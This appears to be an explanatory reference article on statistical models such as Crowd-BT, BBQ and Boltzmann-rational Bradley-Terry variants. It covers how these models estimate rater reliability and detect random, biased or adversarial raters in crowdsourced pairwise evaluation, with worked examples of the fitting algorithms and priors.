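# Detecting random, biased and adversarial raters in crowdsourced pairwise evaluation

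## How does pairwise evaluation work, and in what ways do raters go wrong?

Pairwise evaluation measures quality by asking raters which of two items is better. The items can be photographs, essays, chatbots or single answers from a chatbot, and the raters can be people or language models. Each rater judges some of the pairs, often through a crowdsourcing platform that pays a small sum per task, and a statistical model combines all the judgements into one ranking. Some raters make the ranking less accurate by clicking without looking or by favouring whichever item is on the left of the screen, and a few answer wrongly on purpose. Evaluators seldom know the right answers in advance, so they have to identify these raters largely from the judgements themselves.

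### Comparisons instead of grades

Asking raters to compare two items, rather than grade each one, avoids the problem that people use grading scales very differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared the two methods for aesthetic judgements. One annotator's average grade was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme grades ranged from 10% to 81%. However, a comparison yields only a single bit, which is less information than a grade between 0 and 100 carries.

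People also seem to compare more accurately than they grade. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing marketplace. Each worker gave either numbers or comparisons, and the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons. For distances between cities, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and converted ones 46%. For the areas of circles, the figures were 6% and 18%. Direct comparisons were faster and had a lower error rate on all seven tasks, although two tasks had no known answers, so "error" there meant disagreement between workers.

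*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with experts. Practising attorneys judged legal documents that a language model had written at three deliberately different levels of quality. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the attorneys' comparisons (1 would be perfect) and 0.150 for their scores against a checklist of criteria. The scoring also took more than twice as long.

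The case for pairwise comparison is weaker when the raters are language models. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took answers that a model had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This flipped pairwise preferences in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the two methods in agreement. Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of each rater using a private scale, but irrelevant cues can still sway it, perhaps more easily than they sway absolute scores.

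The results are used mainly for public leaderboards and for training. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives two examples of leaderboards: Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between the answers of two AI models, and CLIC, an image compression competition. A leaderboard position is worth money, which gives some raters a reason to cheat. In training, as Yang and colleagues describe, pairwise preferences underlie reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization, two standard ways of adjusting a language model towards what people prefer.

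### The Bradley-Terry model

Counting wins does not produce a fair ranking. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so most items meet only some of the others, and an item that has met weak opponents will have a flattering win rate. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each item i an unobserved quality number, the score s_i, and sets the chance that i beats j by the gap between their scores:

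P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the chance that i wins is one half. If i leads by 1.386, the exponential is 0.25 and the chance is 1/1.25, or 80%. Gaps add up, so if A leads B by 1.386 and B leads C by the same amount, A beats C 94% of the time, even if nobody compared A with C. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' answers most probable.

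Under the model, raters sometimes prefer the lower-ranked item. If five items have scores spaced 1.386 apart, a rater who follows the model exactly will agree with the true order on about nine of the ten pairs, on average. Real people can be much noisier. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat their judgements of chatbot answers three days later, with their earlier choices hidden, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. One odd answer is therefore weak evidence against a rater, and identifying a bad rater requires a pattern of such answers.

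### Five ways to be unreliable or out of step

In the table, five raters judge the same ten comparisons. The true order is A, B, C, D, E, and the better item is on the left in half the pairs.

| Left – right | Better item | Random | Biased | Adversarial | Reversing | Dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A – B | A | B | A | A | B | A |
| C – A | A | A | C | A | C | C |
| A – D | A | A | A | A | D | D |
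| E – A | A | E | A | E | E | A |
| B – C | B | C | B | B | C | C |
| D – B | B | B | D | B | D | D |
| B – E | B | B | B | E | E | B |
| D – C | C | D | D | C | D | C |
| C – E | C | C | C | E | E | C |
| E – D | D | E | E | E | E | D |
| **Matches** | | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A *random rater* gives answers that do not depend on the items. Much of the literature calls such a rater a "spammer". For yes-or-no labels, *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) defines a spammer as a rater who is equally likely to answer "yes" whether the truth is yes or no. Such a rater may not be looking at the items, may not have understood the task, or may be a bot. The random answers in the table form a cycle, with B over A, A over C and C over B.

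A *biased rater* responds to the items, but also to a cue that should not matter. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) gives screen position and the background design of a document as examples. The biased rater in the table picks the left item unless the right one is far better, which happens only when A meets E. All four mistakes favour the left. In the extreme case, a rater always picks left regardless of the items and would be a spammer under Raykar and Yu's definition.

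An *adversarial rater* knowingly gives wrong answers. Some adversaries reverse every comparison. Others favour a chosen item, as the adversary in the table favours E, and answer honestly in comparisons that don't involve it.

A *reversing rater* mostly picks the item with the lower score. A *dissenting rater* is careful but ranks the items differently from most others (C, D, A, B, E in the table). That is fine on many questions of taste, and Bugakova and colleagues note that people with a minority preference are neither spammers nor malicious.

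A rater can reverse answers without an adversarial motive. Someone who was asked which of two answers is *less* harmful, but read the question as *more* harmful, would give answers that look exactly like sabotage. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) puts both kinds of rater in one category, because a rater who is wrong most of the time may be malicious or may have misunderstood the criteria. The adversary who promotes E also can't be identified from the answers alone, since an honest dissenter with the ranking E, A, B, C, D would give the same ten answers.

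A rater's motive can matter less for the ranking than for deciding whether to pay, retrain or ban the rater. Reliably backwards answers are informative once someone notices and flips them, as Raykar and Yu point out, but random answers remain useless.

### Simple checks and who gets past them

The most direct check is the gold question, a comparison that the evaluator knows the right answer to and hides among the ordinary ones. A random rater passes one gold question half the time and three in a row one time in eight, so a few gold questions are not enough. The choice of pair also matters. Because evaluators need to be sure of the answer, they tend to choose lopsided pairs such as A against E. On that pair, the left-leaning and dissenting raters in the table pass easily, while the promoter of E fails. If the gold question is A against D, the promoter of E passes and the honest dissenter fails.

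When no expert is available, Chen and colleagues suggest making gold questions from the data itself, for instance from pairs that more than ten raters have judged with at least 90% agreement. This takes little extra work, but any mistake that nearly all raters share is then treated as the correct answer.

Attention checks test whether a rater is reading, for example with an instruction to pick a particular option. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgements for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. Attentive adversaries pass these checks, as do careful raters who think the question asks the opposite of what it does, and genuine raters sometimes fail them for innocent reasons. Speed is no more reliable as a sign of a bad rater. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), one of the raters judging 60 pairs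 of stories worked suspiciously fast. The researchers kept this rater's data because the rater was a professional reader with a steady pace and because excluding the answers changed the overall win rates by at most 1.9 percentage points.

The remaining method, checking agreement with the majority, needs no extra questions. But in the table, the biased, adversarial and dissenting raters all match the true order six times out of ten, so any cut-off would either keep all three or remove all three.

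A deeper weakness of agreement between raters, described by Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, is that two people who make the same mistake agree. If both are right 80% of the time on a two-way question and err independently, they will agree on the wrong answer in 4% of cases, which is tolerable. If they share a bias, their agreement overstates their accuracy by more. Two adversaries who always answer wrongly agree 100% of the time.

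There is good evidence that filtering by agreement removes the wrong people. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) applied several common filters to two sets of opinion ratings with known spammers (19 of 123 raters in one and 40 of 207 in the other). The filters often removed people who disagreed and left spammers in. Once they had removed more than about 5% of the raters, the average answers drifted away from those of the genuine participants. Most spammers had answer patterns similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, which made them less random than honest raters. The numbers may not carry over from ratings to pairwise comparisons, but a filter that looks for erratic behaviour would have the same difficulty with a rater who always clicks left.

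### Estimating error without an answer key

Most alternatives to these checks are Bayesian and use three terms. The *prior* is what one assumes about an unknown quantity before seeing the data. The *likelihood* is how probable the observed data would be for each possible value of that quantity. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives the *posterior*, which is what one should believe after seeing the data.

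Suppose 10% of raters answer at random and the rest are careful, answering correctly 80% of the time. A random rater gets exactly five out of ten gold questions right about 25% of the time, and a careful rater about 2.6% of the time. If a rater gets that score, the posterior probability that they are random is 51%, up from a prior of 10%, so they are about as likely to be careful as random.

The example relies on gold questions. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates without them. In their medical problem, several doctors take a patient's history, the records conflict, and nobody knows the true response. If the truth were known, one could count each doctor's errors, and if the error rates were known, one could weigh the doctors' answers to work out the probable truth. The EM (expectation-maximization)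 algorithm starts from a rough guess and alternates between these two steps until the estimates settle. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, treat this as the first model-based approach to the problem that they know of. Four of the six models they compare also estimate separate parameters for each rater.

The result can differ from the majority vote. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, category 1 is correct for 20% of items and category 2 for 80%. Two raters choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. When the truth is 2, the first two raters wrongly say "1" 40% and 30% of the time. When the truth is 1, the third wrongly says "2" only 10% of the time. The resulting probability of category 1 is 0.11, even though two of the three raters chose it.

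Dawid and Skene's method treats every item as a separate question with its own true category. Pairwise questions are related, because ten comparisons among five items all depend on the same five scores. A model of raters for pairwise data therefore has to estimate those scores along with the raters' errors.

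## How does a model estimate rater reliability and the ranking together?

The usual approach adds a reliability parameter for each rater to the Bradley-Terry model. Like Dawid and Skene's method, most fitting algorithms start from a guess and alternate between estimating two sets of unknowns, here the scores and the reliabilities.

The models differ mainly in how they describe a mistake. Below, p is the Bradley-Terry probability that item i beats item j.

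### Crowd-BT: mistakes as flipped answers

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives each rater a probability η (eta) of reporting the true preference between two items rather than its opposite. The true preference is itself a random draw that favours item i with probability p, so even a perfect rater sometimes picks the lower-scored item.

A rater can end up choosing i in two ways. Either the draw favours i and the rater reports it faithfully, which has probability ηp, or the draw favours j and the rater flips it, which has probability (1 − η)(1 − p). Adding the two gives the model:

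P(rater chooses i) = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

When η = 1, this probability is p. When η = 0.5, the p's cancel and the probability is 0.5 for every pair. When η = 0, it is 1 − p, which is what the Bradley-Terry model would predict if the scores were reversed.

Random raters can stay in the data. If a rater has η = 0.5, their answers are equally probable under every possible set of scores, so they have no effect on the ranking. A rater with η = 0 is as useful as a perfect one, because the model reverses their answers.

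### BBQ: mistakes as coin tosses

BBQ, the Bayesian model of Aczel and colleagues, gives each rater a quality q between 0 and 1. With probability q the rater judges the pair as the Bradley-Terry model describes, and otherwise tosses a fair coin:

P(rater chooses i) = qp + (1 − q)/2

The idea of treating some answers as coin tosses predates BBQ. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which is BBQ with q fixed at 0.9 for every rater. They reasoned that people make some errors at a constant rate, however large the difference between the clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they did not explain the 10% figure, and estimates the share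 of random answers from the data instead. BBQ estimates that share separately for each rater.

Crowd-BT and BBQ look different, but a little algebra shows that they have the same form:

ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p) = 1/2 + (2η − 1)(p − 1/2)

qp + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 + q(p − 1/2)

Crowd-BT and BBQ both give answer probabilities of the form 1/2 + c(p − 1/2), where c scales the distance between p and 1/2. In Crowd-BT, c is 2η − 1 and runs from −1 to 1, while in BBQ, c is q and runs from 0 to 1. A BBQ rater with q = 0.8 therefore has the same answer probabilities on every pair as a Crowd-BT rater with η = 0.9.

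So BBQ is Crowd-BT without the reversing raters. If someone contradicts the scores nine times out of ten, Crowd-BT can give them a negative c and reverse their answers, while BBQ can only set q near 0 and ignore them. In Crowd-BT, however, negating all the scores and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves the predictions unchanged. BBQ has the advantage of ruling out this reversed solution, which a later section discusses.

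### The Boltzmann-rational model: mistakes as noisy perception

The third model puts the reliability parameter inside the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)):

P(rater chooses i) = σ(β(s_i − s_j))

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, derived the formula above from a model of how people compare items. A rater sees a noisy version of each item's score, s_i + ε_i/β, and chooses whichever item looks better. The rater therefore picks i whenever ε_j − ε_i is smaller than β(s_i − s_j). If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the difference between two noise terms follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula. A large β means little noise. For an adversary, Jin and colleagues assume that the perceived score is a constant minus s_i, which amounts to a negative β. The size of β then measures how well the rater discriminates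 between items, and its sign shows whether the rater answers honestly or backwards.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation, calls it "Boltzmann-rational", and restricts β to a range from −1 (an adversary) through 0 (a random rater) to 1 (an ideal one). In Jin and colleagues' model, β can be any real number.

There are also versions for language-model judges. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) allow only positive β, arguing that language-model judges rarely behave adversarially and differ mainly in how well they distinguish answers of similar quality. *Who can we trust?* (2026) also gives each judge its own discrimination parameter, but its main version uses the judges' preference probabilities, not just their final choices.

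The three models coincide when β and c are both 1 or both 0, and the two that allow reversal also coincide at −1. Between these values, the models differ qualitatively. The table shows how often a rater picks the worse item when adjacent scores from A to E are 1.386 apart, as in the earlier example. The settings for the last two columns make the raters equally likely to pick the worse item in the closest pairs.

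| Pair | Exact Bradley-Terry rater | BBQ, q = 0.5 (same as Crowd-BT, η = 0.75) | Boltzmann-rational, β = 0.447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A – B | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| A – C | 5.9% | 27.9% | 22.5% |
| A – D | 1.5% | 25.8% | 13.5% |
| A – E | 0.4% | 25.2% | 7.8% |

The BBQ rater is wrong at least 25% of the time, even on easy pairs, because half of their answers are coin tosses. The Boltzmann-rational rater makes fewer errors as the gap between the items grows, and eventually almost none. The first model represents inattention, while the second represents difficulty telling the items apart. Real raters presumably have both problems, and *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulates raters who have a β and also a fixed probability of flipping their final answer.

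The choice between BBQ and the Boltzmann-rational model matters most for isolated blunders. If a good rater misclicks and picks E over A, BBQ with q = 0.9 gives that answer a probability of 5.4%, while the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 gives it 0.4%. When the fitting algorithm adjusts the scores, an answer's influence is the slope of its log-likelihood, which is 0.065 here in BBQ and 0.996 in the Boltzmann-rational model. The misclick has about fifteen times as much influence in the second model, unless the algorithm lowers that rater's β, which also reduces the influence of their good answers. However, BBQ cannot represent a rater who is unreliable on close pairs but reliable on easy ones, so it gives too little weight to that rater's easy answers.

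Jin and colleagues also object that Crowd-BT does not extend naturally to raters who rank three or more items at once, whereas the noisy perception form does. Aczel and colleagues propose working around this in BBQ by breaking a ranked list into weighted pairs. For ordinary pairwise data, neither form is clearly better, and in the tests described later the two often produce almost equally accurate rankings.

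### Fitting BBQ

BBQ's likelihood is awkward to maximize because each answer contributes the logarithm of a sum. If we knew which answers were coin tosses, we could discard them and fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the rest. Aczel and colleagues therefore use the EM algorithm, with a hidden indicator for each answer that equals 1 if the rater judged the pair and 0 if the rater tossed a coin.

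The expectation step (E-step) works out how probable it is that each indicator is 1, given the current estimates. By Bayes' rule this probability is

g = qp / (qp + (1 − q)/2)

where p is now the Bradley-Terry probability of the item that the rater actually chose. For a rater with q = 0.9, choosing A over B gives g = 0.94, choosing B over A gives 0.78 and choosing E over A gives 0.07. From here on, each answer counts as a fraction g of a real comparison.

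The maximization step (M-step) then updates the parameters. A rater's new q is essentially the average of their g's, adjusted by a prior. The prior is a Beta distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1, and the default is Beta(10, 2), which has a mean of 0.83. For a rater with n answers the update is

new q = (sum of the rater's g's + 9) / (n + 10)

so the prior has the same effect as ten earlier answers, of which nine were real judgements and one was a coin toss.

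The random rater in the earlier table, for example, got five of the ten comparisons right. If the scores are already correct and q starts at 0.9, the ten g's add up to 7.92, so the new q is 16.92/20, or 0.85. Further rounds give 0.82 and 0.80, and q settles at 0.79. That is high for somebody who answers at random, mostly because of the prior. With a flat prior, the same ten answers would give a q of 0.19.

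Updating the scores requires a second set of hidden variables. BBQ uses strengths λ_i = exp(s_i), so that p = λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j). The sum in the denominator ties each item's strength to those of its opponents, which rules out a simple formula for the update. The solution comes from *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (Caron and Doucet, 2010), which showed that an established algorithm for the Bradley-Terry model is a form of EM with suitable hidden variables.

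In BBQ, these variables describe an imaginary race in which each item i arrives after an exponentially distributed time with rate λ_i, and the first to arrive wins. Item i then beats item j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), as in the Bradley-Terry model. The probability density for "i wins at time z" is λ_i exp(−(λ_i + λ_j)z), which has no λ_i + λ_j denominator. Its logarithm is log λ_i − λ_i z − λ_j z, so each strength appears in separate terms. Because z is not observed, the E-step replaces it with its expected value, 1/(λ_i + λ_j).

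The resulting update for an item is

new λ_i = (W_i + 4) / (sum over opponents j of N_ij/(λ_i + λ_j) + 0.1)

where W_i is the sum of the g's for the comparisons that i won, and N_ij is the sum of the g's for all comparisons between i and j. The 4 and the 0.1 come from the default prior on each strength, a Gamma distribution with shape 5 and rate 0.1. Suppose an item has strength 40 and has won 15 out of 20 effective comparisons against opponents that also have strength 40. Its new strength is 19/0.35, or 54, compared with 60 if there were no prior. The prior stops an unbeaten item's strength from growing without limit. It also fixes the overall level of the strengths, which the comparisons leave open.

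The algorithm repeats the two steps until the scores barely change. It returns a single best estimate, the peak of the posterior, rather than the whole distribution.

### Fitting the Boltzmann-rational model

Hidden coin tosses are no help here, because the Boltzmann-rational model is not a mixture. BoRaEM, the algorithm of Shejole and colleagues, instead gets rid of the logistic function with a device from *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Polya-Gamma latent variables* (2012). For one answer, let x be β times the score of the chosen item minus the score of the rejected one, so that the answer has probability σ(x). The logistic function satisfies

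σ(x) = ½ · exp(x/2) · (average of exp(−ωx²/2))

where the average is over a random variable ω (omega) with a Pólya-Gamma distribution. If one knew ω, the log-likelihood of the answer would be x/2 − ωx²/2 plus a constant. That is a parabola, and it is easy to maximize. The E-step therefore replaces ω by its expected value:

κ = tanh(x/2) / (2x)

This equals 1/4 when x is zero and shrinks as x moves away from zero in either direction.

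The M-step holds the κ's fixed and alternates between raters and scores. For each of a rater's answers, let d be the chosen item's score minus the rejected item's. It is positive when the answer agrees with the current ranking. The rater's new parameter is

new β = ½ · (sum of d) / (sum of κd² + 1)

The 1 in the denominator comes from a Gaussian prior on β with mean 0 and variance 1, which pulls β towards 0 for raters with few answers. If a rater's contradictions add up to more than their agreements, β is negative.

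With the β's fixed, the best scores solve a set of linear equations, one per item, that weight each comparison by β²κ. A rater with β = 0 therefore has no influence. Because β is squared, a reversing rater has as much weight as an equally consistent honest one, but their negative β makes their answers push the scores in the opposite direction.

Doubling every score and halving every β changes no prediction, so the data cannot determine the scale. After each round, Shejole and colleagues therefore shift the scores so that their average is zero, rescale them so that their root mean square is 1, and adjust the β's to compensate. As a result, β can fall outside its nominal range of −1 to 1. For example, if the five items A to E are on this scale, a rater who follows the original Bradley-Terry model exactly has a β of 1.96, which the update formula allows.

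For the same random rater, again with the scores already correct, BoRaEM's estimate drops from its starting value of 0.8 to 0.23 in one update and settles at 0.20, about a tenth of the way from random to exact. BBQ gave this rater 0.79 out of 1. The difference comes mostly from the priors. BBQ's prior favours good raters, while BoRaEM's is centred on randomness, and BBQ with a flat prior would also put the rater close to random. When raters give only a handful of answers each, a reported reliability can mostly reflect the prior, so such numbers are hardly comparable across models.

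Other groups fit the same equation with gradient methods. Jin and colleagues alternate gradient steps between the scores and the reliabilities. Xu and colleagues optimize the logarithm of β, which keeps β positive, and fix the scale by constraining the logarithms to sum to zero.

### Fitting Crowd-BT

In the main version of Crowd-BT, Chen and colleagues maximize the likelihood plus a penalty term, so the method is not fully Bayesian. They alternate between fixing the η's to improve the scores with a standard optimizer and fixing the scores to improve the η's with an optimizer that keeps them between 0 and 1.

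The starting point matters because the likelihood can have several peaks. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with η = 1 for everyone if the raters are better than random on average. If bad raters might dominate, they suggest setting each rater's initial η to their accuracy on a few gold questions. Shejole and colleagues write that Crowd-BT needs gold questions to start, but Chen and colleagues, who introduced the model, call for them only when bad raters might dominate.

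The penalty term prevents infinite gaps between scores, a problem that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model also has. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other, C and D have each beaten the other, and A or B has won every comparison with C or D. Raising the scores of A and B and lowering those of C and D then always makes the data more probable, so the best-fitting gap between the two groups is infinite. Chen and colleagues add a virtual item with a fixed score and pretend that a perfect rater has compared it with every real item twice, with one win and one loss. This links all the items and keeps the gaps finite. A weight determines how much these imaginary comparisons count.

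The virtual item acts as a prior on the scores. With a weight of 1, the penalty for each score is exactly the log density of a logistic distribution centred on the virtual item's score. The η's have no such penalty, so the model can estimate a rater as perfectly reliable from only three answers if they all fit the ranking.

There is also an online version, which is Bayesian and updates after every answer. It describes each score by a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance v, and each rater's η by a Beta(a, b) distribution. After an answer the exact posterior no longer has this form, so Chen and colleagues calculate its approximate mean and variance and continue with the Gaussian and Beta distributions that match them. When a rater chooses i over j, the mean for i changes as follows:

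new μ_i = μ_i + v_i · [ a·exp(μ_i) / (a·exp(μ_i) + b·exp(μ_j)) − exp(μ_i) / (exp(μ_i) + exp(μ_j)) ]

The first fraction is the probability that i is truly preferred, given this rater's answer, and the second is the same probability before the answer. The score changes by the difference between them, multiplied by the score's variance. Suppose two items start with equal scores and a variance of 1. If the rater is at Beta(10, 1), an expected η of 0.91, i's score rises by 0.41. If a and b are equal, it doesn't change. If the rater is at Beta(1, 10), it falls by 0.41, because under the model this rater usually reports the opposite of the true preference.

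How much an answer changes the rater's expected η depends on the pair. If the two items are equally good, the expected η stays the same, since neither choice is evidence of a mistake. If one item is almost certainly better, a rater whose η has a Beta(10, 1) prior starts with an expected η of 0.91, which rises to 0.92 if they choose that item and falls to 0.83 if they choose the other.

Each update takes the same short time however much data has already come in. The updates are used to decide which rater to ask about which pair next. Chen and colleagues choose the rater and pair expected to change the model's estimates most, with extra weight on learning about the raters. Each update is approximate, so the result depends slightly on the order in which the answers arrive, and a full fit to the same data usually gives a somewhat better ranking.

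In the 2013 Crowd-BT paper, only the online version of the model has explicit priors, and its prior on raters is a Beta distribution. Aczel and colleagues instead describe Crowd-BT as a Bayesian model with Gaussian priors on both items and raters.

### What the convergence guarantees cover

Aczel and colleagues present guaranteed convergence as a main advantage of BBQ over Crowd-BT. This guarantee is a general property of EM. The E-step uses the current estimates to construct a simpler function that touches the true objective at the current point and lies below it everywhere else. The M-step then finds the point that maximizes this function. The true objective is at least as high as the simpler function at the new point, so it never falls from one round to the next, and the algorithm settles at a stationary point, where the slope is zero.

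An update in BBQ can't lower the posterior, but it can lower the likelihood. For example, if the random rater's q started at 0.19, where their answers are most probable, the next update would raise it to 0.54 because the prior outweighs ten answers.

Like EM, an alternating method such as Crowd-BT never worsens the objective if both halves accept only steps that improve it, as well-built optimizers do. EM's remaining advantage is practical, since each update is a formula with no step size to tune. The gradient-based implementation of Crowd-BT that Aczel and colleagues tested failed to converge with only one or two raters.

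A stationary point may not be the global maximum, or even a local one. In the Boltzmann-rational model, for example, if every score and every β is zero, all answers have probability one half and the slope is zero in every direction, so an algorithm that reaches this point stays there. BoRaEM starts with all scores at zero and every β at 0.8. The published listing updates the raters first, which would set every β to zero and leave the algorithm stuck, so a working program has to update the scores first.

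Some of the papers prove more than this, under stronger assumptions. Jin and colleagues show that if their algorithm starts close enough to the true scores and reliabilities, it approaches them at a steady rate, up to an error that shrinks with more data. In practice they start with every reliability at 1, which they acknowledge assumes that most raters are trustworthy.

Shejole and colleagues prove that any local optimum of BoRaEM's M-step lies within a certain distance of that step's global optimum. This guarantee does not extend to the algorithm's final answer. The theorem also assumes that all scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1, which means that even the best item would beat the worst only 55% of the time. The algorithm rescales the scores to a root mean square of 1, well outside that range. The proof also requires far more comparisons than the number of raters multiplied by the number of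 items. In the larger of their two real datasets, which contains face photographs, that product is about 37 million, but there are only 250,249 comparisons. None of this shows that BoRaEM works badly, but the evidence for it comes more from experiments than from the theorem.

In the strongest result on whether the estimates are correct, Xu and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood estimates approach the true scores and reliabilities as the number of comparisons grows, up to the arbitrary shift and scale. The proof assumes that every judge can receive every pair, that the answers are independent and that they follow the model with positive β's. It applies to the true maximum of the likelihood, which the optimizer may not find.

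The assumption that the answers follow the model is the most likely to fail, because it rules out any cue that several judges share. Xu and colleagues warn that a high β indicates sensitivity to the learned ranking, not objective correctness. If most judges prefer longer responses, the learned ranking will partly reflect length, and a judge who consistently rewards length can receive a high β.

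## How does a model tell a random rater from an adversarial one, and how much data does it need?

A random rater agrees with the ranking about half the time, and a reversing rater much less often. The difference would be plain with thousands of answers per rater, but crowd raters usually give only a few dozen.

Suppose three raters each judge 40 pairs of items. The evaluator knows the items' scores, which stay fixed, and the higher-scored item in each pair has an 80% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model. On average, a careful rater who follows the model exactly picks the higher-scored item 32 times, a random rater 20 times and a reversing rater 8 times. All figures for this example are this reference's own calculations.

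### How much each answer reveals

The careful rater picks the better item 80% of the time and the random rater 50%, so an answer that agrees with the scores is 1.6 times as probable from the careful rater. An answer that contradicts them is 0.4 times as probable (20% against 50%). Evidence from many answers is combined by multiplying these ratios or adding their logarithms. Natural logarithms give the total in nats, and 4.6 nats correspond to odds of 100 to 1. Each agreement adds 0.47 nats in favour of "careful" and each contradiction subtracts 0.92. A careful rater produces four agreements for every contradiction, so the evidence grows by 0.19 nats per comparison on average.

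Telling a random rater from a reversing one is exactly as hard as telling a random rater from a careful one, because flipping every answer makes the reversing rater look careful and leaves the random rater random. Careful and reversing raters are much easier to tell apart, with each comparison providing an average of 0.83 nats of evidence.

The evidence also depends heavily on the pair:

| Chance that the better item wins | Careful or random: nats per comparison | Comparisons for 100 to 1 | Careful or reversing: nats per comparison | Comparisons for 100 to 1 |
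|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 | 229 | 0.08 | 57 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 24 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 94% | 0.47 | 10 | 2.45 | 2 |

These figures are averages for a careful rater, so an unlucky one will need more comparisons. If the careful rater in the example agrees on exactly 32 of the 40 comparisons, the odds against their being random are about 2,200 to 1. Forty comparisons between nearly tied items would typically give odds of only about 2 to 1.

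Lopsided pairs are therefore useful for testing raters, but they add little to the ranking because it is already clear which item is better. The Fisher information, p(1 − p), is a standard measure of how much one careful answer reveals about the gap between two scores. It is 0.24 for the 60% pair and 0.055 for the 94% pair. An evaluator who compares only items of similar quality, such as the top few chatbots on a leaderboard, will learn about the items but very little about the raters.

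### What each model concludes

The table shows the most probable reliability parameter for raters with exactly 32, 20 and 8 agreements. The Boltzmann-rational model uses the example's scores without rescaling them.

| Model and prior | Careful | Random | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-BT (η), no prior | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Crowd-BT (η), Beta(10, 1) prior | 1 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| BBQ (q), Beta(10, 2) prior | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
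| Boltzmann-rational (β), no prior | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Boltzmann-rational (β), Gaussian prior | 0.93 | 0 | −0.93 |

Without a prior, Crowd-BT and the Boltzmann-rational model both identify all three raters correctly. They flip the reversing rater's answers, so the 32 contradictions count as wins for the better items.

BBQ can't represent a reversing rater, and with a flat prior it would estimate q = 0 for both the random and the reversing rater. With the published Beta(10, 2) prior, the reversing rater's q is 0.39. Each of that rater's contradictions then counts as 0.21 of a real comparison and each agreement as 0.51, for a total of 6.6 effective wins for the worse items and 4.1 for the better ones. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would count 32 and 8, so BBQ makes the rater far less harmful, but the rater still pushes the ranking in the wrong direction.

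Among raters who had not passed a vision screening, Aczel and colleagues found some with less than 50% agreement and described them as systematically disagreeing with the majority. This may be too strong, because a random rater would fall below 50% about half the time. The unscreened raters made 33 comparisons each on average. In the 40-comparison example, "reversing" becomes a better explanation than "random" only at 13 agreements or fewer, and about 19 in every 1,000 random raters would score that low by chance and look adversarial.

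An adversary who promotes a single item is harder to find. Suppose the favoured item appears in 8 of the 40 pairs and is the worse item each time. The adversary always chooses it and judges the other 32 pairs carefully. That gives about 26 agreements in 40, and Crowd-BT would estimate η at 0.73, the same as for an honest but somewhat careless rater. A single η per rater can't show that the extra errors all involve the same item.

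### When the prior decides the verdict

BBQ's estimates for the same three kinds of rater change a great deal with the number of comparisons, even though the raters' behaviour stays the same:

| Comparisons | Careful | Random | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

After ten comparisons, the prior makes all three raters look decent. Even after 400, the random rater's q is well above zero.

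The online version of Crowd-BT can show the same effect. In simulations, Chen and colleagues gave it a Beta(10, 1) prior, "to reflect our starting assumption that all annotators are very good". In the earlier table, that prior moves the estimate for the reversing rater from 0 to 0.39, which is closer to random than to reversing.

The Gaussian prior of Shejole and colleagues has the opposite effect on newcomers. A careful rater has a β of only 0.77 after ten comparisons and 0.93 after forty.

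Removing the prior doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate then becomes too sensitive to chance variation in the data. A random rater has between 14 and 26 agreements out of 40 in 96% of cases, and over that range Crowd-BT without a prior gives estimates of η from 0.25 to 0.75.

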